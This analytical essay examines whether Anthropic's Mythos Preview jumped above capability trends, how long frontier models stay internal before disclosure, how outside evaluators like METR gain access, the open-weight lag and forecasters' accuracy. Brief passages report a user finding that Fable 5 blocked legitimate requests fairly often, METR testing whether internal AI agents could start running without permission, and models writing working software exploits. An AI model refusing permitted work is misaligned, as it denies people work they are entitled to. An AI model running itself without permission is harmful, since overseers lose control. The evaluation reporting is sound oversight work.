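Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models. *How good is Mythos?* used public scores from all the main developers, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. METR estimated the model's time horizon.

| Estimate | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, slope ratio | General ability, Anthropic's models only | Progress 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast |
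| Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 | General ability, Anthropic's models only | 5.8 points above the old line, or 5.1 months |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability, all developers | One to two months ahead |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cybersecurity, all developers | 0.75 months ahead |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, all developers, April version | 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| METR | Long tasks, mostly in software | At least 16 hours (range 8.5 to 55) |

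### How Anthropic measured the bend

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It has the same equation, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal, so its scores differ from the public ones. With the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also began to calculate a slope ratio. The company takes the models that raised its own record and picks one as a breakpoint. It then fits one straight line to the earlier part of the record and another to the later part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of two would mean that the rate of progress had doubled.

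Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

The ratio varies this much because the method spreads one large step over different lengths of time. Suppose progress continues at the old rate $r$, and a single model arrives $m$ months ahead of trend, $\Delta$ months after the breakpoint. A line from the breakpoint to that model gives

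$$\text{slope ratio}=\frac{r(\Delta+m)}{r\Delta}=1+\frac{m}{\Delta}$$

A one-off lead of five months produces a ratio of 3.5 if the breakpoint was two months earlier, 2.25 if four months earlier, and about 1.4 if a year earlier. A high ratio that rests on one new model therefore can't show that growth has sped up. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

The distance from the old line is easier to interpret. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. This estimate is rough too, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic gives the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview a 95% range of 156.2 to 162.8, a width equal to almost six months of progress at the old rate.

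### Why the general jump looks smaller from outside

Anthropic had been behind the public frontier, so part of the jump was catching up. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists Opus 4.6 at 156 on the public ECI and an OpenAI model released a month later, on 5 March, at 160. Anthropic's usual pace would have added about one point in that month, which leaves OpenAI about three points ahead. If the public and internal indices have similar scales, roughly half of Mythos Preview's 5.8 points only brought Anthropic level with OpenAI.

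*How good is Mythos?* estimates a public ECI score for Mythos Preview from the benchmark results in Anthropic's system card. The first estimate was 160.4, about one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The second estimate replaced the faulty programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and added a few other benchmarks. It was 161.5, two months ahead of trend, with a range from 0.3 to 4.5 months ahead.

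A third estimate, 1.6 months, came from converting AECI scores to the public scale. Such conversions are not independent evidence, because they still rely on Anthropic's scores. The writer Benjamin Todd contrasted Anthropic's chart, which seemed to show six months of progress in 2.2 months, with a public chart on which Mythos Preview was on trend. A reader pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's scores, which the public one had converted so that it could include other companies' models. Todd agreed to clarify this.

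The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam and roughly on trend on OSWorld, a test of computer use. Removing SWE-bench Pro lowers the second estimate by 0.9 points, or more than half a month. The model may also have memorised some SWE-bench Pro solutions. Anthropic had an AI judge estimate how likely it was that the model had memorised each solution. The median was 42% for SWE-bench Pro and 35% for SWE-bench Verified, even though SWE-bench Pro uses code chosen because it was less likely to appear in training data. Either the model had seen more of the solutions than expected, or the judge's estimates are unreliable.

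METR's time horizon estimate for Mythos Preview fits ordinary progress but can't rule out a large jump. The estimate is 16 hours, up from 12 for Opus 4.6. That increase is 0.4 of a doubling, or about two ECI points, which the existing trend would produce in a little under two months. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6. But the estimate's range is 8.5 to 55 hours, which corresponds to anywhere from 2.5 ECI points below Opus 4.6 to 11 points above it, and METR's tasks stop giving reliable measurements at about 16 hours.

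On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026) predicted a time horizon of 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* He based this on the model's benchmark scores and the relationship between such scores and time horizons in 14 reasoning models. His forecast suggests that the benchmark scores did not imply a huge leap on long tasks, though a result of "at least 16 hours" is a weak check on the forecast because it sets no upper limit.

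### Cybersecurity

The estimates for cybersecurity are further apart. *How good is Mythos?* pools several tests, including some by the UK's AI Security Institute and Microsoft. It puts Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within four weeks of the announcement, 1.36 months ahead. About a month later, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead and GPT-5.5 three months ahead, with a 90% interval of one to five months for GPT-5.5.

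Part of the explanation is that testers had two versions of Mythos Preview. Some used an early version, saved partway through development, that was very close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. When *How good is Mythos?* appeared, no model had completed the harder of two simulated networks the AI Security Institute was using. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

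Whether Mythos Preview looks like a jump also depends on the benchmark. The best evidence against a jump came from CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because its instructions are unclear. Anthropic has since dropped it because of saturation too, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5 (summer 2026). Newer, harder benchmarks clearly separated the April version of Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

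Epoch AI's seven-month figure mostly measures exploit development, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and the evidence of a jump in it is weaker. Among 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic's programme for these partners came with up to $100 million in credits, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a model that is better at finding flaws.

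Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Other partners reported few false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were its accuracy and its ability to identify which flaws mattered.

### Which date to use

A model's lead over a trend shrinks by one month for every month later its score is dated. With a date of 7 April, Mythos Preview's score was 5.8 points above a trend line that rises by 13.6 points a year, so the model was $12\times 5.8/13.6=5.1$ months ahead.

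| Date given to Mythos Preview | Months ahead of Anthropic's old line |
|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use | 6.5 |
| 7 April, announcement | 5.1 |
| 9 June, public release of a similar model | 3.0 |

The first and last rows are misleading, because they change the rule for one model only. The other models on the line have release dates. If every model had the date of its first internal use instead, the whole line would move earlier as well. Let $\bar L$ be the average number of months that Anthropic's earlier models spent in internal use before release. Mythos Preview spent 1.4 months in internal use before its announcement, so its lead becomes

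$$5.1+1.4-\bar L$$

If earlier models had also waited 1.4 months, the lead would still be 5.1 months. It would be 6.0 months if they had waited half a month and 3.5 months if they had waited three months. An outsider would need internal dates for the earlier models to know which figure is right.

The 6.5-month figure is also flawed because it pairs the finished model's score with the date of an early version. Epoch AI estimates that in cybersecurity, the April version was ahead of the early one by three to four months of ordinary progress. Staff in February therefore didn't yet have all the capabilities that the April scores measured.

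*How good is Mythos?* points out that every other model in its comparison is dated by its general release. The 9 June figure addresses this reasonable objection, but the model released to the public that day was Mythos 5, which was better than Mythos Preview. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic gives the new model an AECI score of 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview 158.9. That is a gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks, almost the same as the 2.3 points Anthropic's old line would have risen. Mythos 5 was therefore still about five months ahead of that line on its release date.

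### Rivals, later models and inputs

The dates leave a gap of several months to explain, at least within Anthropic. In general ability, rival models were close to Mythos Preview both before and after its announcement. OpenAI's March model was within a point or two of Mythos Preview's estimated public score. GPT-5.5 then scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, a varied set of computer tasks, compared with 82% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was also about four to five times cheaper per unit of text, so it could do more on the same budget. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within four weeks of the 7 April announcement, so the model very probably existed in some form by then. The industry's internal frontier may therefore have moved very little that day.

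Rivals were further behind in exploit development. Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI still rated the April version well ahead of GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute, which tested Opus 5 for Anthropic, reported that only Mythos Preview had completed the institute's harder simulated network. But the institute judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview similar overall, so Mythos Preview's three successes on that network may be partly due to luck.

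Anthropic's next models at first seemed to return to the earlier trend line. Opus 4.7 was one point above it, within the usual scatter, and Opus 4.8 was on it. This could mean the Mythos Preview score was an error. Zvi suggests instead, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was a larger model. He adds that Anthropic probably evaluated it after a longer delay than its other models. If he is right about size, the two Opus models followed the trend for smaller models, so we can't tell from them whether the jump lasted.

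The models from June onwards are more informative. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview had been. Opus 5 then scored 162.1, statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's score, and became the first Opus model clearly above the line. Anthropic concludes in the Mythos 5.1 system card that the jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward" and did not permanently speed up progress.

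The scores support a shift, but they don't rule out faster growth. Anthropic recalculates the AECI with every release, and in the September version Mythos 5 scores 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0. The gain of 2.5 points in 12 weeks is slightly less than the 3.1 that the old slope predicts. At twice the old slope, Mythos 5.1 would have scored about 165.7, which is inside its 95% range of 158.2 to 169.0. Errors that affect both models in the same way partly cancel, so the comparison is more precise than that range suggests, but it can't exclude a modest acceleration.

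A permanently shorter disclosure lag could also cause a lasting shift. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 1.4 months before the announcement, so its predecessors would have had to be in internal use for about 6.5 months for the shorter lag to explain the whole gap. That seems unlikely if Buck and Anders are right that companies now release most models fairly soon after finishing them. A smaller change in the lag could explain part of the gap.

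Outsiders can't directly check what went into these models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic has not disclosed the size, design, training data or training methods of Mythos 5. Mythos Preview's high price fits Zvi's suggestion that it is a larger model, though prices also reflect demand and profit margins. Opus 5's performance is harder to explain by size alone, because it reached the same level and Opus is supposedly the smaller line, but Anthropic may have made its Opus models larger too.

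### Anthropic's explanation

In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to specific advances made by people. It interviewed the researchers involved, who had made little use of the AI models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the research details are commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers some more information.

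Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. A bend in the index would count towards that threshold if AI caused it but not if a human breakthrough did, so Anthropic had a stake in the explanation it was judging.

Anthropic also had evidence about how much the new model helped its staff. Their survey answers averaged about a fourfold gain in productivity compared with using no AI. Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, since research also needs computing power, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast:

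$$40^{a}=2\;\Rightarrow\; a\approx 0.19,\qquad 4^{0.19}\approx 1.3$$

The older models that helped build Mythos Preview presumably contributed less. This argument depends on Anthropic's estimate of how strongly progress responds to productivity, which outsiders can't check. METR suspects the survey answers were too high, and a lower figure would make it even less likely that AI caused the bend.

Outsiders can check whether later models kept moving further above the old trend line, as they should have if AI had caused the bend and each model was speeding up work on the next. Mythos 5 did not move further above it. After a preliminary test on 38 difficult software tasks, METR called the model's results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". This is evidence against a growing feedback loop, but it doesn't confirm that a human discovery caused the bend, because a larger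 model or a bigger training run would produce the same pattern of scores.

### Which parts of the jump survive

The evidence for a jump is strongest in exploit development. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the April version is three months ahead of every developer's trend, and it is clearly ahead of its closest rival on newer tests. A comparable jump in finding flaws remains unproven.

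In general ability, Anthropic moved about five months ahead of its own earlier trend and stayed ahead, but much of that gain was catching up with OpenAI. The public frontier probably moved only one or two months ahead of trend, and possibly not at all. By June, Fable 5 was about half a point above the trend across all developers in Epoch AI's September data. The early estimate that progress was now 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast has not held up, because later models improved at about the old rate.

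## How long models exist before outsiders learn of them

Few models have dates as clear as those of Mythos Preview. Outsiders usually don't know when training ended or when staff first used the model, and the known lags are measured between different pairs of events.

| Model | Lag starts | Lag ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
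| OpenAI's first reasoning model | Early form exists inside, by November 2023 | General release, September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | General release, 16 April 2025 | Nearly 4 months |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Contest, July 2025 | General release | Months, exact length unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
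| Models of the Mythos class | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Exists inside, by 15 July 2026 | Disclosure, 14 August 2026 | At least 30 days |

Buck and Anders count GPT-4's seven-month lag from the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text. OpenAI still had to tune and test GPT-4 after that, so the finished model did not exist for part of those seven months. For the first reasoning model, they count from an even less finished system, "Q*", which existed inside OpenAI by November 2023 and which they treat as an early form of o1. Q* was probably much weaker than the model OpenAI eventually released.

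According to Epoch AI's data table, OpenAI announced o3, a later reasoning model, in December and released it in April, so people knew about it for almost four months before they could use it. The released version may have differed from the one announced.

In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5 that August but would not release the Olympiad model for months. During that time the public knew the capability existed but could not try it.

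Even the 15 weeks for the Mythos class may be too short. A commenter under *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post about who gets to use the best models, recalled that Fable 5 was at first available for only "the day or so". The post describes late June as a time when the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price. If that is right, steady public access began some weeks after 9 June.

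Model 2 has no release date. Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report as a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (2026). The report covers models as of 15 July, so Model 2 was at least 30 days old by then. Anthropic says Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and evaluates but doesn't intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff still use it "heavily", alongside Mythos 5.

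### Are the lags growing or shrinking?

Most of the apparent fall in the table's lags, from seven or ten months to a few weeks, could come from the choice of dates. The table measures GPT-4's lag from the end of pretraining but Mythos Preview's from first internal use, which comes later. No two developers' lags in the table have the same starting and ending events.

A table like this also makes recent lags look short, because it can't include a model until outsiders learn of it. Suppose that half of the new internal models each January stay secret for 3 months and half for 15, for an average lag of 9 months. A table compiled in December 2026 will include both kinds from January 2025 but only the 3-month kind from January 2026, since the others will still be secret. The average lag will seem to have dropped from 9 months to 3, although the true average is the same.

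Every row describes an OpenAI or Anthropic model, and each is included because someone at or close to the company eventually gave a date. Seven rows covering about six models would be weak evidence for a trend even if the dates were comparable.

People who follow the companies disagree about whether this delay is getting shorter or longer. Buck and Anders think that developers now release most models soon after training and testing them. Acharya and Delaney wrote in 2025 that systems well ahead of public ones increasingly stay hidden inside companies. Both could be right, because a company can release its main products quickly and still keep a growing number of models like Model 2 for its own use.

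### What METR saw inside four companies

The best way to measure the gap would be to let an outsider test the internal models. METR came close to this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. The exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to any product launch, whereas most of METR's earlier evaluations had concerned particular public models.

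The exercise was about whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without permission. METR's published summary gives no figure for how many months ahead of public models the internal ones were, and METR was careful not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview in the second week of the exercise. If Anthropic shared its best model throughout, METR had access to Mythos Preview about a month before the public heard of it.

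Any participating company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, up until the company approved the private information METR wanted to publish. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. A company could therefore have left to avoid revealing that its internal models were far ahead of its public ones.

METR later worked with Anthropic alone, under several different agreements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had access only to the company's internal risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

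| Exercise | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Best internal models and private information | Withdraw silently, and redact or anonymise its own private information |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, published in October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part of the review or veto its publication |
| Acceleration assessment at Anthropic, August to October | Internal performance data, surveys and interviews, without unrestricted access to unreleased models | Redact any private information |

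Companies' formal control over reports differed considerably from the control they used. Anthropic could have blocked the misalignment review but made no redactions. It had no such veto over the industry-wide report from the pilot, yet companies removed several interesting details from that report, and METR flagged a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted the acceleration assessment heavily and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

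The terms of that last assessment did help readers in one way, by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so outsiders can at least learn what kind of thing is missing. The table is incomplete in places because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

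Outside scrutiny adds further delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The public could read Anthropic's account after 30 days but had to wait 16 weeks, until 5 November, to read METR's partial disagreement.

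### The size of the gap in capability

How much progress a lag hides depends on how fast the company is improving its models. At Anthropic's old rate of 13.6 points a year on its own index, a 15-week lag hides about four points. Lorica reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, so the same lag would hide almost eight points. That estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

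A more direct comparison is available for August 2026, but it is qualitative. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of an unreleased model, Model 2, as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic also found Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Another unreleased model, Model 1, was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even inside the company. Nothing in these descriptions suggests a second leap like the one Anthropic reported in April, but they are Anthropic's own and cover only one company on one date.

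### What an insider's knowledge is worth

Buck guesses that the private information that comes with a job at a leading AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would be as useful for making AI go well as knowing now everything he would know 2.5 months from now, including what he would pick up from rumours. That is shorter than several of the lags in the table, but his estimate measures how useful the information is, while the lags measure how long models exist before outsiders learn of them.

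The crystal ball shows the whole industry, whereas an employee gets early news of only one company. Buck is also already well connected, so a member of the public would gain more months of advance knowledge from the same job.

He also ranks knowledge of new capabilities second, behind knowledge of how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong when they do, and how the people in charge react to bad news. He ranks technical advances last because he thinks that most of them matter little for safety and that the companies have few big secrets left. But he lists some that mattered, such as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them.

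Buck is not very sure of his 2.5-month estimate. Company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he would like someone to run a proper survey. One reader, commenting on *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, objected that people inside a company work on an idea for years before the company knows whether it will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but the reader still found them a much better guide to the future than public discussion. If so, the 2.5-month figure understates the value of early hints about methods. Another reader thought that working inside a company can make people less informed in some ways, because staff who are sure they have the secret to a capability may ignore outside research on it.

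### The guess of three to six months

*Model access for third-parties* gives a longer estimate, predicting that publicly available models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. This guess is about future access, not knowledge, so it doesn't contradict Buck's. The post gives reasons to expect longer lags but doesn't show how it calculated the range. The 15 weeks for the Mythos class, or about three and a half months, fall within it.

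The same lag matters more when progress speeds up. Let $U(T)$ be how many times faster the best model at time $T$ makes research, and $\delta$ the lag. Insiders then have an advantage of

$$\frac{U(T)}{U(T-\delta)}$$

If $U$ grows exponentially, this ratio stays constant. If $U$ grows faster than that, the ratio rises even if the lag doesn't. The post uses figures from a forecasting model in which, by February 2029, the best internal AI speeds up software research 84-fold, while a three-month-old AI model speeds it up only 9-fold. They probably overstate the gap for most outsiders, as the post acknowledges, because most outsiders' work is less suited to AI than software research is.

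Readers pushed back hardest on the related suggestion that the Mythos generation might be the last that companies sell widely. One asked how AI companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The reply was that this outcome was only plausible, with maybe a 10% chance, and that existing models could bring in more money for some time as more businesses adopt them. Another reader suggested that companies could keep making older models better and cheaper for customers while using the largest new ones only internally. Neither answer shows that customers would keep paying more once a rival offered something better, so the revenue objection seems strong as long as there are close rivals.

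Others disputed the post's expectation that safeguards would contribute little to the gap. A researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI systems reported that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been a huge problem for their work. Another, who mostly reviewed documents and thought through strategy, found that Fable 5 blocked requests reasonably often. These reports suggest that the gap in what people can do with a model may last well after its release, at least in sensitive fields.

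### Open-weight models as a second route

A capability can also become public when another developer builds a model that has it and releases the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, study and modify the model, and no company can withdraw it or redact the results.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These figures don't quite match, because the frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points would take almost seven months.

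Part of the difference may arise because the first closed model to pass an open model's score usually overshoots it, so counting from that closed model's release tends to make the lag look shorter. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score by almost two points five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. A straight line between the two closed models' scores passes 151.6 in late September, which puts Kimi K2.6 nearly seven months behind.

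The gap also varies by field and may be growing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. By October 2026, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure comes from a different index, so it doesn't establish a trend.

Cybersecurity is a good test of this route, because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public largely for its skill at finding unknown flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. In October, less than seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also write working attacks, using flaws that others had already found. Given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, the model wrote working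 attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Restricting one model for six months therefore did not keep the skill of writing attacks out of public hands, though this doesn't show that an open-weight model could find such flaws by itself.

But a hidden capability won't necessarily become public within about half a year. Buck and Anders think that developers of open-weight models rely heavily on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Outsiders can distil a model only if they can query it, and nobody outside Anthropic can query Model 2. The measured lag also starts when a closed model is released. If companies held their best models back for longer, open-weight developers would get outputs to train on later and would probably fall further behind the internal frontier.

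Open-weight scores may also overstate how good the models are. Some readers of Buck's post argued that open-weight developers do less to keep test questions out of their training data. Another reader couldn't reconcile the small gap with a strong impression that companies have kept many trade secrets. The reader suggested that distillation might let outsiders copy results without knowing the methods, that the open models might be worse than they look, or that the secrets might not matter much.

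### Forces on the lag

Competition is the main force that shortens the lag. A company can charge extra for the best model only while it is the best, which is usually a few weeks. So a developer that holds back its strongest model for three months will often find a rival selling something comparable, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could now afford to hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4.

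This pressure weakens if one company pulls well ahead. Buck and Anders expect this could happen if a company's own AI speeds up its research. The leader would then lose few customers by waiting to release a model, and each month of private use would help it build the next one. It might also worry that a release would help rivals catch up through distillation.

Security review and government involvement also lengthen the lag. More dangerous models need more testing and stronger safeguards before release. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that governments will become more involved in release decisions and will act slowly, although companies may offset some of the delay by testing faster. One commenter thought that even giving outside researchers access to an unreleased model might now require government approval, which would be very new.

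These forces mostly affect release. Disclosure is easier because a company can describe a model without selling it or revealing how it works. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. If a model first appears at a random time between reports, the next report would come one and a half to three months later on average. The delay would be about a month longer if every report's coverage ended as long before publication as the August report's did. Regular reports could keep the disclosure lag short even if the release lag grew to years. Companies might also show their best models privately to investors, who would then learn of a capability before the public.

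Buck and Anders point to products such as research assistants and coding agents, which do a whole task and show little of the model behind it. If companies sell more AI in this form, outsiders may use the newest model and still learn less about what it can do.

### What outsiders can still see

Some inputs to AI development are hard to hide. Large computing sites need land, buildings and a lot of electricity, and publicly traded companies have to report their spending. Job advertisements and well-known researchers' changes of employer hint at companies' priorities. Andrews (2026), in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)*, argues that research papers, staff moves and financial filings showed for years before ChatGPT that larger models would keep improving, and that most of the industry dismissed this evidence. Andrews writes with hindsight, which makes the useful signals much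 easier to pick out.

A company's inputs are better evidence of what it could train than of what it has trained. Total spending doesn't show how much computing power went into one model, and even specialists often don't know. Epoch AI's table gives an estimate of training compute for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, but not for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests how much this kind of tracking can miss. METR had Anthropic's own figures for training compute and staffing, which outsiders have to guess from buildings and job advertisements. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic had would still have underestimated how much faster its models were improving.

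## Who was surprised: forecasts and public reactions

If hidden information makes AI progress look sudden, people with more of that information should be less surprised. Forecasts can test this, because they record what people expected before the results came in.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with several groups' predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

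Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to survey experts, superforecasters and the public. The table combines Todd's figures with two later rounds of the survey, reported in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

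| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Todd, from August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 (median) | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
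| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 (median) | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, so it is shorter than METR's usual measure.

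Some of these errors are smaller than they look. A commenter pointed out that the model that scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro had solved five of 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven points. FrontierMath scores also rose when Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. But even before the correction, models had passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 a year early, and Todd was more optimistic than most. When LEAP began, only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

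### Why company leaders may look well informed

Company leaders may have forecast AI progress well for reasons other than inside information. People who expect fast progress are more likely to start an AI company. When progress beats most expectations, anyone who habitually guesses high will look well informed.

Commercial interest also encourages bold predictions, which help a company attract investors and staff. Many of these predictions are too vague to score. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

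A leader's forecasting record depends on which statements someone chooses to grade. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers a small number of the most prominent public predictions. It has settled five, and only one came true. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Prominent predictions are not a representative sample, and a verdict of "missed" doesn't show whether a forecast was wrong by months or decades. Still, the list suggests that "slightly too optimistic" is too generous a description of leaders' forecasts.

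Leaders can also make their own forecasts come true. In a 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. A chief executive who intends to spend ten times as much has inside information that this forecast is wrong, but the information is about the company's plans rather than an existing capability.

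Employees' forecasts are a better test than leaders' forecasts, because employees also have private information but have less reason to advertise and less power over budgets. Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. The industry experts' forecasts were largely similar to those of economists. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared industry experts, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists two groups at a time, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

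This is weak evidence against hidden information as the main cause of surprise. Three-quarters of the industry group worked outside those five companies, so their answers could hide a difference among the quarter who worked there. Most of the questions were also about 2030 or 2040, and learning of advances a few months early helps little with forecasts that far ahead.

Inside information also can't explain much of the gap between experts and superforecasters, because only 20 of the roughly 340 experts on the panel worked at the five companies.

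### Outsiders who were paying attention

Some outsiders forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast what the best AI scores would be at the end of 2025. Most of them had found the survey through the X account or newsletter of the website AI Digest.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
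|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

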